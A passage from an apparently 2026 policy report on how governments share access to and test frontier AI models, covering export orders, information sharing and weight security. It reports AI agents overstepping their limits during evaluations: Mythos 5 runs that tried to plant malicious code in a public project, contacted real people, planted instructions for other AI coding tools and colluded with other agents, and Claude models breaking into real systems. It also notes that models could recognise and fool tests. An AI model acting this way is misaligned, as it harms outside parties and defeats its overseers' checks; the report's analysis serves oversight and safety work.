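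The American centre had reached a different conclusion a few months earlier. Its assessment of DeepSeek V4 found that open models were falling further behind the American frontier, according to *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). Both conclusions could be right, because the American assessment covered five fields and UK AISI's covered only hacking. But a government that relied on only one of these studies could misjudge how much time it has to prepare.

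Even open models may not be available to every government immediately. In August 2026, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the delay for safety evaluation with security partners it had vetted. If developers of open models regularly delay releases this way, they will also decide who can test their models early, though only for a short time.

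### What should institutes tell each other, and when?

A government that can't share access to a closed model may still be able to share what it learned. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, asks what the British and American institutes should tell the rest of the network. She argues that sharing can help governments agree on risks, build trust, avoid duplicating work and make fewer conflicting demands on companies.

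She weighs these benefits against two main dangers. The information might belong to a company, which could stop cooperating if an institute passed it on. Or a leak might help someone build a more capable model or misuse an existing one. She sorts information into three groups:

| Recommendation | Examples |
|---|---|
| Share by default | Testing standards, software for running tests, definitions of AI incidents, lessons about running an institute |
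| Decide case by case | Detailed test methods, risk forecasts, test results after a model's release |
| Withhold from the network for now | Results before release, access to unreleased models, weights, detailed reports of security incidents at AI companies |

Institutes might still share some results in the last group with particular allies. A result can also move between groups over time. For example, Thurnherr would have institutes withhold a pre-release finding until the model is out and then reconsider whether to share it.

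This protects the institutes' relations with companies, but it delays information when other governments may need it most. Suppose British testers found that an unreleased model could break into hospital networks. If they told other governments only after its release, hospitals elsewhere would lose several weeks to prepare. The testers might be able to warn them about the type of attack without naming the model or explaining how it worked. Thurnherr recognises that the level of detail matters and says future research should divide her broad categories further.

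Her advice also assumes that Britain and the United States have better information than other members and need companies' goodwill to get it, but this may change. If governments could compel companies to provide information, they would have less reason to protect that goodwill. She also warns that too much sharing could lead every institute to use the same methods and make the same mistakes. The 2024 exercise supports this concern, because the teams found the errors in the mathematics test only after their separate set-ups gave different answers.

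Canada's institute would share somewhat more. In its 2026 proposal, ISED separates what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the developer. It suggests that evaluators could keep methods for getting past a model's safeguards from the public but send them securely to members of the network. Thurnherr suggests deciding case by case whether to share detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities.

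Both approaches could work for a method that many models are vulnerable to. Other governments could use it to test models they already have access to, including open ones. But if the method worked only on one company's unreleased filters, most other governments couldn't use it, and each extra recipient would increase the risk of a leak.

Developers prefer a more cautious version of the same idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes sharing some biological test results publicly and some only with trusted experts, and keeping the rest private. Companies would share information more widely only when they were highly confident that doing so was safe. This caution is sensible for instructions on making a pathogen, but a company could also use it to keep an embarrassing score private.

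### The network and its members in late 2026

The network has moved from testing models together towards agreeing on how to test them. According to the UK government, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in late 2025, and Britain took over as coordinator. The American centre remains a member but didn't take part in the July 2025 exercise. In February 2026 NIST said the centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network while promoting high-quality measurement.

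Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first joint guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how to choose existing tests, get a model to show its abilities and find faults in the test set-up. The guide should help new evaluators avoid mistakes like those in the 2024 exercise. But it doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people, or detailed advice on testing agents, which all matter a lot for judging danger. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says further guidance will focus particularly on agents.

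As of October 2026, Adan and colleagues had found no joint exercise published after the July 2025 one. Guides take fewer resources to produce than joint tests, and members can agree on them without a developer's permission. But a guide can't show whether two institutes that follow it will get the same result.

Some members also work in pairs. Canada's institute signed a $1 million partnership with UK AISI in July 2025 to fund alignment research, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The partnership isn't an agreement to share access to models.

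It is unclear how much of the 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States is still in use. The two countries' institutes both tested GLM-5.2 in the summer of 2026, but they used different tasks and published separate assessments. That September, a White House request to developers interrupted UK AISI's early access to new American models.

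## Can a developer's home government block foreign testers?

The US government can block foreign testers from an American company's model, and it did so twice in 2026. In June it used export law to bar all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for 18 days. In September it asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and Anthropic, at least, appears to have complied. Britain regained access in October, but without any published guarantee that it will last.

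### The June export order

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. In the weeks before, UK AISI, the US government and several private groups had attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None of them found a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

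In a letter on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or to Mythos 5, which has weaker safeguards. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

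The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An unnamed official told Axios that another company had found a jailbreak and that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only minor, previously known flaws, which other public models could also find.

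Allied governments lost access too. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the EU lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, reportedly asked for an exemption for British people and companies. An unnamed American official called this "completely illogical" in a New York Post story reposted in Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026).

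On 26 June, Lutnick loosened the order for a list of approved organisations, all American. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that he announced on 30 June that he had withdrawn the controls. By then Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and on releases of these models. Lutnick didn't explain in his letter what that promise involves, but the promise may have made Anthropic more willing to accept later requests.

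### Who decides on early access?

In late June the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a few government-approved partners. A source told CNN that OpenAI agreed, according to Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*. OpenAI then confirmed publicly that it was limiting the release at the government's request. Sam Altman told employees in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

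In July, CNBC reported that the US government was now deciding which organisations could use Anthropic's and OpenAI's most advanced models early. The report relied on two unnamed people, as Constantin (2026) notes in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. It concerned Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which give selected organisations early access to models with strong hacking abilities, mainly so that those organisations can fix their own systems. The White House said participation was voluntary. A US official quoted in Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control Over Who Gets OpenAI and Anthropic’s Most Powerful* said decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies".

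Both accounts could be partly right, because the June order gave companies a strong reason to accept voluntary requests. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) questions how voluntary the government's pre-release review can be when export controls may follow.

### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations did get access. Anthropic's announcement said that only "a set of U.S. organizations" could use the model and that the company was working with the US government to add foreign partners. At about the same time, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before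 its release, so the problem might have been limited to Anthropic.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI. Politico cited two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). The companies declined to comment and the White House didn't reply.

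*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connects the request with Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. It is unclear whether UK AISI had seen any of them before launch.

The senior official told Politico that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models. The official also gave a simpler reason, "Because they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model. But UK AISI had tested both Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before release. Either American agencies had reviewed those models first, or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

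The security argument has some force, because a model that finds unknown software flaws is most dangerous before anyone has fixed them, and every extra early user makes a leak slightly more likely. But a few British testers working through the developer's servers add much less risk than a wide release. They might also find flaws that American agencies miss, and British hospitals and banks use much of the same software as American ones.

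Making UK AISI wait could also mean that it never tests a model before release. Suppose American agencies take the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, and UK AISI needs 20 working days, or 28 calendar days. Both would finish within 30 days if they tested at the same time, but testing one after the other would take 58 days, and a company with competitors might not delay its release by another four weeks.

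### How Britain and outside experts responded

The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said of the risks that "no country can tackle them alone" and pointed to the test of GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. British officials were reportedly more worried in private, telling the Financial Times they feared American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

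Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent" and said that UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart. If he is right, American officials are also worse off when UK AISI can't test a model. Chatham House had argued after the June order that keeping foreign safety institutes out weakens the evidence and cooperation governments would need in a shared crisis, without making America better prepared.

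Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more restrictions. He wrote that a British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On this view, American officials might see a British-led network of safety institutes as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Such a reaction would fit the US centre's task of protecting American technology from foreign regulation.

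### The reversal and what followed

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. Trump's representatives and the two companies didn't immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026) adds that the Telegraph credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, and said the change also covered Google DeepMind. Politico had named only OpenAI and Anthropic in September, so it is unclear whether Google had ever withheld anything.

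Narayan confirmed the next day that UK AISI would keep its early access, so the reversal is better documented than the request. He said he was "very confident" the institute could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). No named American official appears to have confirmed the request or its withdrawal.

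The interruption lasted 17 days from Politico's report, or 40 days from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

It is unclear whether UK AISI tested Mythos 5.2 or Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released them in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR report on Mythos 5.2's capabilities, but METR has its own arrangement with Anthropic. The British government doesn't say which models it receives, so the public can't easily check Narayan's assurance.

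The EU has had less access. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 on 10 September, more than two months after Lutnick withdrew the export controls. It didn't have Mythos 5.1 at that point. There is no public record of the EU AI Office, or any institute outside Britain and the United States, getting comparable access to unreleased American models. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* says developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator.

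### What a home government can use

| Means | What the US did in 2026 | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and asked both companies to hold models back from UK AISI | None publicly known |
| Procurement | Told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models; the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk | Restricts government buyers, not what a company shows foreign testers |
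| Export controls | Required a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Binding, with penalties, but on a disputed legal basis |
| Classification | Kept the benchmark and threshold for "covered" models secret | Can stop officials sharing findings; doesn't normally cover a company's own model |

The September request seems to have worked without a legal order. Anthropic had good reason to comply, because the administration had already punished it through procurement. In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the R Street Institute. RUSI points out that a company in this position has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" access. Officials may not have needed to threaten Anthropic or OpenAI in September, and there is no public evidence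 that they did.

Of these four means, only export controls clearly forced a company to cut off foreign users. A single department can use them to cut off every foreign tester immediately. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that new rules normally require. The government doesn't publish these letters, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive*. The official in charge of export controls told Congress in July that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't have to, according to S&P Global (2026).

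A court might have struck down the order. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, including Russia and China. That was odd, according to the Harvard Law Review, because he applied the order to foreigners from everywhere. He also cited a broader power to set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

A foreigner who queries a model on an American server also probably isn't receiving an export. The Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software isn't an export if it transfers no technology or source code, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many lawmakers thought existing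 law didn't cover it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued over the June order, but courts may never settle the question because Lutnick withdrew the controls so quickly.

Rozenshtein thinks export law applies most clearly to model weights, so a British tester with only an account on Anthropic's servers has a better legal argument than one asking for a copy of the weights. But an account is easier to take away. Anthropic closed access within hours even though it disagreed with the order, and a foreign tester couldn't have forced it to fight the order. A tester who already had a copy of the weights in London could have kept running it, though that might have caused a serious dispute with the US government.

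### What other countries can offer or threaten

Britain's main asset is its testing skill. After Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during a test, UK AISI investigated why and published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) in October. Anthropic carried out its own analysis. Such work is valuable to developers, but it gives Britain leverage over the White House only if American officials also want the results. Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the US to keep its access, but neither government has published what, if anything, Britain offered in return.

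The EU can threaten fines and exclusion from a large market, but these threats work less well against a company whose home government has forbidden access than against one that is simply reluctant to give it. If the EU demanded access that an American export order prohibited, the company would have to break one of the two laws or leave the European market. The EU's powers may not have covered Mythos 5.1 at launch, because Anthropic offered it only to American organisations and it probably wasn't on the European market.

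Britain could pass a law requiring tests before release. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argues that governments should make independent testing mandatory because an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth". A British law couldn't override an American export order, but it would help against an informal request like the one in September, because a company could tell the White House that the law required it to let UK AISI test the model.

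Countries could also threaten to stop buying from American AI companies. RUSI expects the June order to encourage governments to support their own models or rely on open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. A group of British companies, including BAE Systems, has announced plans for a "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Such a model could take years to build, and Chinese open models are still months behind the American frontier in hacking ability. The threat may therefore worry American companies, which could lose customers, more than it worries officials deciding who can test a model next month.

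According to a University of Surrey press release about a paper on the June controls, governments should negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A useful guarantee for UK AISI would limit its wait for the American review and let it start testing before the model's release. G7 members discussed a "trusted partners" scheme in June. Chatham House warns that a scheme for only some countries would increase fears of a gap between those with access and those without. Britain would have a good chance of joining because it is a close American ally with a respected testing institute. Kenya, which has neither advantage, would probably have to wait for the public release.

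## What are the benefits and risks of more governments having access?

Several governments testing a model are more likely to find a dangerous flaw than one government is, and more countries would get early warning about models their citizens will use. But each additional tester could also leak secrets, and would be another group running dangerous experiments. The balance of benefits and risks depends mostly on whether governments hold copies of a model's weights or only use the model on the developer's servers. Much of the argument is based on reasoning rather than experience, because few governments have had early access to a closed model.

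### More chances to find a flaw

To illustrate the value of independent testing, suppose a model has a serious flaw and each of three governments has a 40% chance of finding it. If their tests are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is

$$1 - 0.6^3 \approx 0.78$$

If the three run identical tests, they all find the flaw or all miss it, so the chance stays at 40%. Real tests fall between identical and fully independent. The British and American teams that tested o1 in 2024 used different hacking tasks and got conflicting results, so their tests were at least partly independent. However, a model that recognised all three governments' tests could fool all of them.

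Shared software also makes tests less independent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes use Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software. This saves new testers a lot of work, but a bug in Inspect could distort the scores of every institute that uses it. Testers can reduce this risk by writing their own tasks and checking surprising results with other software.

More testers also raise more false alarms. If each of the three has a 10% chance of reporting a flaw that isn't there, the chance of at least one false alarm is 27%. To settle disagreements about whether a flaw is real, testers need to repeat each other's work on the same version of the model. Charnock and colleagues therefore want evaluators to keep access to a model after newer ones replace it. They add that independent repeat tests stop a developer from publishing only its best runs.

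Governments also know different things. They keep some national security information even from allies, so a French tester might check for a threat that British and American testers have never heard of.

A government's knowledge of languages is a weaker reason to give it its own access. In 2025, Kenya's staff wrote fraud tests that Singapore ran for them, and the same arrangement could work for an unreleased model if the developer agreed. Kenya would still need to see the model's answers, because automated graders make many mistakes in Kiswahili.

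### Political pressure and early warning

If more than one government can test a model, one can publish findings that another does not. The American centre reportedly had to stop publishing reports on leading models in June 2026. That September, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra, an American model, attempted unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5. People who relied only on the American government's reports would probably not have learned this.

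Cavanaugh and Camilleri think UK AISI could act as an "honest broker" because Britain is neither of the two AI superpowers. But Britain depends on American companies to grant access and on the White House not to interrupt it. A foreign tester is therefore a useful check on the American centre only while the American government allows it.

Early warning matters most for countries that will use a model but had no part in making it. For most of these countries, a prompt, honest summary from a government that has tested the model would be enough. They need their own access mainly if they can't rely on getting that summary.

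Openness by Britain and the United States may also have a diplomatic benefit. Thurnherr describes it as a possible "confidence building measure". Other countries face risks from models they don't control, and may be more willing to cooperate if they can see that someone is taking those risks seriously.

### Theft of the weights

Every copy of a model's weights is another target for thieves. As an illustration, suppose each holder of the weights has a 2% chance of leaking them in any year. If a developer and nine governments hold copies, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak in a year is

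$$1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 0.18$$

If ten holders of a model file each have an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18% a year and 64% over five years. If one holder's chance is 10% instead, the yearly chance of at least one leak rises to 25%. Nobody can undo a leak, because thieves can copy the file as often as they like.

This calculation applies only to governments that hold copies. If the nine governments use the model on the developer's servers, the developer is still the only holder, and the yearly chance of losing the weights stays close to 2%. The governments' accounts may raise that chance a little, since each one gives an attacker another way into the developer's systems. Someone could also steal a tester's login and use a model without safeguards until the developer noticed and closed the account.

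*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known standard for protecting weights. It has five security levels. A system at level 1 can stop amateurs, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and dishonest insiders, and level 5 should withstand a powerful state that has made the system a priority target. A developer can't reach level 5 quickly, because it has to plan some of the buildings and hardware years ahead.

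Developers are well short of that. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put both companies at level 3 or below. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied their defences, said they weren't "even fully" at level 3. Anthropic acknowledged in August that its security wasn't sufficient against sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. The breach suggests that governments wouldn't be the only weak point, though it doesn't mean the researchers could have taken the weights.

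It is unclear whether any government tester has said publicly which RAND level it meets. Some governments may well be able to guard a file better than the companies do, since they run secure sites for military secrets. That still wouldn't make a second copy a good idea, because the developer's copy would remain as easy to steal as before.

The law may also discourage developers from handing over copies of their weights. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. A developer that gave copies to nine governments would find it harder to show that its weights were protected.

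### Leaks of findings and know-how

Test findings can be dangerous even if the model's weights are secure. A report on a model's safeguards may contain a working attack, and Thurnherr points out that leaked results could show competitors or malicious groups which lines of research are worth pursuing. This risk grows with the number of governments that receive detailed findings, even if they have no access to the model.

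Know-how can also leak without anyone copying a file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the techniques behind AI systems and notes that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can be enough for some of them. Testers who work inside a company pose a bigger risk of this kind than testers who query its model remotely. Sharing token probabilities also carries some risk because, according to Charnock and colleagues, testers can use them to work out details of a model's size and design.

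Charnock and colleagues think serious leaks by evaluators are unlikely and that companies can manage the risk with methods other industries already use. These include accounts that expire automatically, records of what each visitor opened, and rules that limit people to what they need for their part of the work. Such measures work well for documents and logins, but they can't control what visitors remember from conversations with engineers.

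### Using a test for other purposes

A government might use early access to attack its rivals. Charnock and colleagues mention that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model in a cyberattack, and intelligence agencies have reasons to want such help. Under the American order of June 2026, the director of the NSA, which hacks foreign networks, decides which models count as covered. UK AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ. These agencies have the expertise that testing needs, but if a test revealed an unknown flaw in foreign software, they might prefer to exploit it rather than report it.

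There is no public evidence that a government has misused test access this way. When a government tests a model on the developer's servers, the developer can check its logs for requests unrelated to the test. This is harder with hacking tests, because legitimate requests look like attacks. If a government tests in a classified environment, the developer may see no logs at all.

Commercial misuse could happen by accident. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several companies may carry know-how from one to another. A government that supports its own AI industry would be more tempted to misuse what it learns. If Britain's planned "fully sovereign" model goes ahead, for example, American companies might worry about what British testers tell its builders. Ordinary queries to a model reveal little about how a company built it, so the concern applies mostly to deeper access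 and information about training.

### Costs for developers

Ten governments testing at the same time don't have to take longer than one. The computing cost is also fairly small. At about $10 a run, ten governments could each do 3,000 long hacking runs for about $300,000 in total.

Engineers' time is harder to provide. OpenAI met UK AISI about once a week in 2025 and built special versions of its systems for the testers. It would struggle to do this for ten governments at once. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation, and that they follow common standards instead of negotiating every detail.

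The risk that matters most to the governments already testing models may be that developers become less open. OpenAI and Anthropic might tell ten governments much less about their filters than they told two, so the first two would learn less than they do now.

### Duplicated work and undemanding testers

Testers are scarce because government institutes compete for engineers with companies that pay far more, so it would be wasteful for ten institutes to run the same public tests on the same model. In guidance summarised by UK AISI, France's institute advises evaluators to identify first which decision a test will inform and which results would change it. By that standard, it is often worth repeating a test that gave a surprising result, but not testing for a tenth time something everyone already accepts.

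Each extra tester also helps less than the one before. In the 40% illustration, a third independent tester raises the chance of finding the flaw by 14 percentage points, but a tenth raises it by only 0.4 points. A tenth holder of the weights still adds 1.7 points to the yearly chance of a leak, almost as much as the second.

Thurnherr also worries about a "race to the bottom", in which developers move to the countries with the weakest safety standards. With voluntary testing, a company could stay where it is, give early access to the government that asked for the least, and then advertise that a government had tested its model. There is no public case of this so far, but customers would find it hard to spot, since most governments don't publish the terms of their tests.

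Governments could make this harder by agreeing on minimum terms, such as 20 working days and a helpful-only model, and stating publicly when a test doesn't meet them. They should be more careful about agreeing on a single method. Thurnherr notes that a strategy becomes harder to correct once several institutes have adopted it.

### When testing itself causes harm

Tests can harm people who have nothing to do with them, as UK AISI's July 2026 incident showed. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), Mythos 5 was much worse than the overall figures suggest. It took an unauthorised action in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

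The agents tried to get malicious code into a public software project, sent messages and files to real people, and tried to plant instructions for other companies' AI coding tools. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used accounts it had created, so the runs were not fully independent. The 21% may partly reflect that agent's influence on others.

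UK AISI also made mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task by permitted means, although agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions. The institute had no dedicated real-time monitoring of the tests. The unauthorised activity began on 25 July, but staff discovered it only on 28 July, when a general security system detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute admits that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented real-world harm.

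Companies have had similar accidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and one of Meta's models hacked another company during a test. If experienced teams make these mistakes, new institutes with smaller staffs will probably make them too.

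Keeping the weights with the developer doesn't prevent such accidents, because an agent can attack real systems through an ordinary account. Preventing them depends on how well the tester contains the agent. UK AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests, and two months after the incident, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its evaluations. By then, it had tightened its control of internet access and begun monitoring tests in real time. It tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a fully simulated environment, where the model couldn't affect anything real. This is much safer, but a simulation may be easier for a model to recognise.

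In November, the Australian government published *Securing AI testing environments*. The guidance tells organisations to give agents login credentials that expire quickly, to practise emergency shutdowns, and not to rely on a model's instructions or built-in safeguards to contain it. Before switching off a model's safeguards for a government, developers could reasonably ask it to show that it meets standards like these.

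### Should every country test?

Governments could organise their testing in three main ways:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Every country tests everything | Many independent checks, and no country has to trust another | Highest cost, and the most chances for leaks and accidents |
| One country leads and others rely on it | Cheap, and secrets stay in few hands | One mistake or political order can mislead everyone |
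| Countries divide the risks between them | Each can build deep expertise | Only one check on each risk |

The second arrangement is closest to what happens now with unreleased models, except that two countries, Britain and the United States, now lead. The Trump administration's interventions in 2026 affected both, which exposed the arrangement's weakness.

*AI Safety Institutes* suggests dividing the work by region or by subject. Whether this is better than having every country test everything depends largely on time. Suppose three countries face three risks, and a country that spends all its time on one risk has a 40% chance of finding a flaw there. If each country instead splits its time equally between the three risks, it needs only a 16% chance on each for the group to have the same 40% chance, provided the tests are independent. A third of the time might be enough for that if setup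 is quick, but a tester who has ten days and needs six to set up each kind of test can't prepare for even two of them.

Dividing the risks among countries therefore makes most sense when test windows are short or a subject needs rare specialists, as nuclear weapons do. With longer windows, it is better for at least two countries to check each of the most serious risks.

It would probably work best for two or three governments to independently test new models for the most dangerous abilities, using the developer's servers. Other governments could send them tests in their own languages and receive the findings before the model is released, with enough detail about the methods to judge the results. This would provide most of the benefit of extra testers with much less risk. Countries without access would still have to trust the testers, so it would help if the testers came from governments that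 don't always agree.

### What could governments share with China?

Thurnherr's proposals concern the international network, and China isn't a member. Her two main questions still apply to sharing with China, though. Does the information belong to a company, and could it help someone build or misuse a more capable model? Governments could share much less with China under the second question, because China is a rival with its own frontier developers and a large hacking force.

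Giving Chinese testers early access to an American model would be the hardest kind of sharing to justify. Even if they could only run the model on the developer's servers, they could use it to look for flaws in American software before anyone had fixed them. A promise not to do so would be difficult to verify. Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities are also a poor choice to share because, as Thurnherr notes, the same methods can help people misuse models.

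Information that prevents accidents is a better candidate for sharing. An agent that escapes from a Chinese test could damage computers anywhere, so other countries benefit if Chinese testers contain their models well. UK AISI's incident report and the Australian guidance are already public. Governments could go further by agreeing on what counts as a serious AI incident and whom to contact when an agent attacks another country's systems. This wouldn't require either side to reveal how its models work.

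China and Western governments could also run the same harmless tests on an open-weight model, each on its own computers, without needing access from a company. They could then compare transcripts to find out why their scores differed, as Singapore, Britain and the United States did in 2024. Written exchanges would be safer than visits, because people can easily give away know-how in conversation. Each side would learn something about the other's testing methods but, if the tests covered mathematics or reading comprehension, not much that could help it make a weapon.

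## Can several governments test a model without holding a copy?

When governments test a model on the developer's servers, the weights stay in one place, but the developer can read every test question. Secure hardware can now hide both the questions from the developer and the weights from the testers. In summer 2026, Singapore's institute and a nonprofit each tested a closed Google model this way, although they had to trust Google more than the method is meant to require. No group of governments is publicly known to have shared such a test. The method suits fixed sets of questions much better than open-ended attacks by experts.

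### The two secrets

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides of an outside test have secrets to protect. The developer wants to hide the weights, and usually the model's architecture, training methods and safeguards. The tester wants to hide the questions, because a model that has trained on them can get a high score without having the ability being tested. Questions about weapons or hacking may also be dangerous to leak, and a government may have classified them.

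Let $P_D$ be what the developer wants to keep private and $R_D$ what it requires from the tester, with $P_T$ and $R_T$ for the tester. There is a "mutual privacy problem" when

$$P_D \cap R_T \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_T \cap R_D \neq \varnothing$$

The second condition is less obvious, since a developer doesn't need to know the questions. But it must check that a tester with a helpful-only model isn't misusing the model, and the easiest way is to read what the tester types.

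Bucknall and colleagues think current practice protects the developer much better than the tester. A developer can record everything that passes through its interface. Some developers promise certain customers not to, but a tester can't verify this. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. Accidental leaks also seem to be common. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models.

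A developer could also cheat on purpose. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from cues such as steering wheel position, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout.

So much secrecy has drawbacks, because outsiders can't judge the quality of a test they can't see, and developers can often help testers who explain their methods. After an early audit by the group now called METR, Anthropic staff wrote that they could have helped it find more if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give testers more information instead, and that an accreditation body could check the quality of secret tests. Their reply is convincing for test questions that a government wants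 to reuse, but less so for tests of safeguards, where UK AISI's frequent exchanges with OpenAI and Anthropic led directly to fixes.

### Interfaces, visits and go-betweens

With **structured access**, a tester uses a model through an interface that allows only certain operations, while the weights stay with the developer. Commercial fine-tuning services already work this way. An interface could also let testers study activations. The tester would submit a small program, the developer would approve and run it, and the tester would get back the output.

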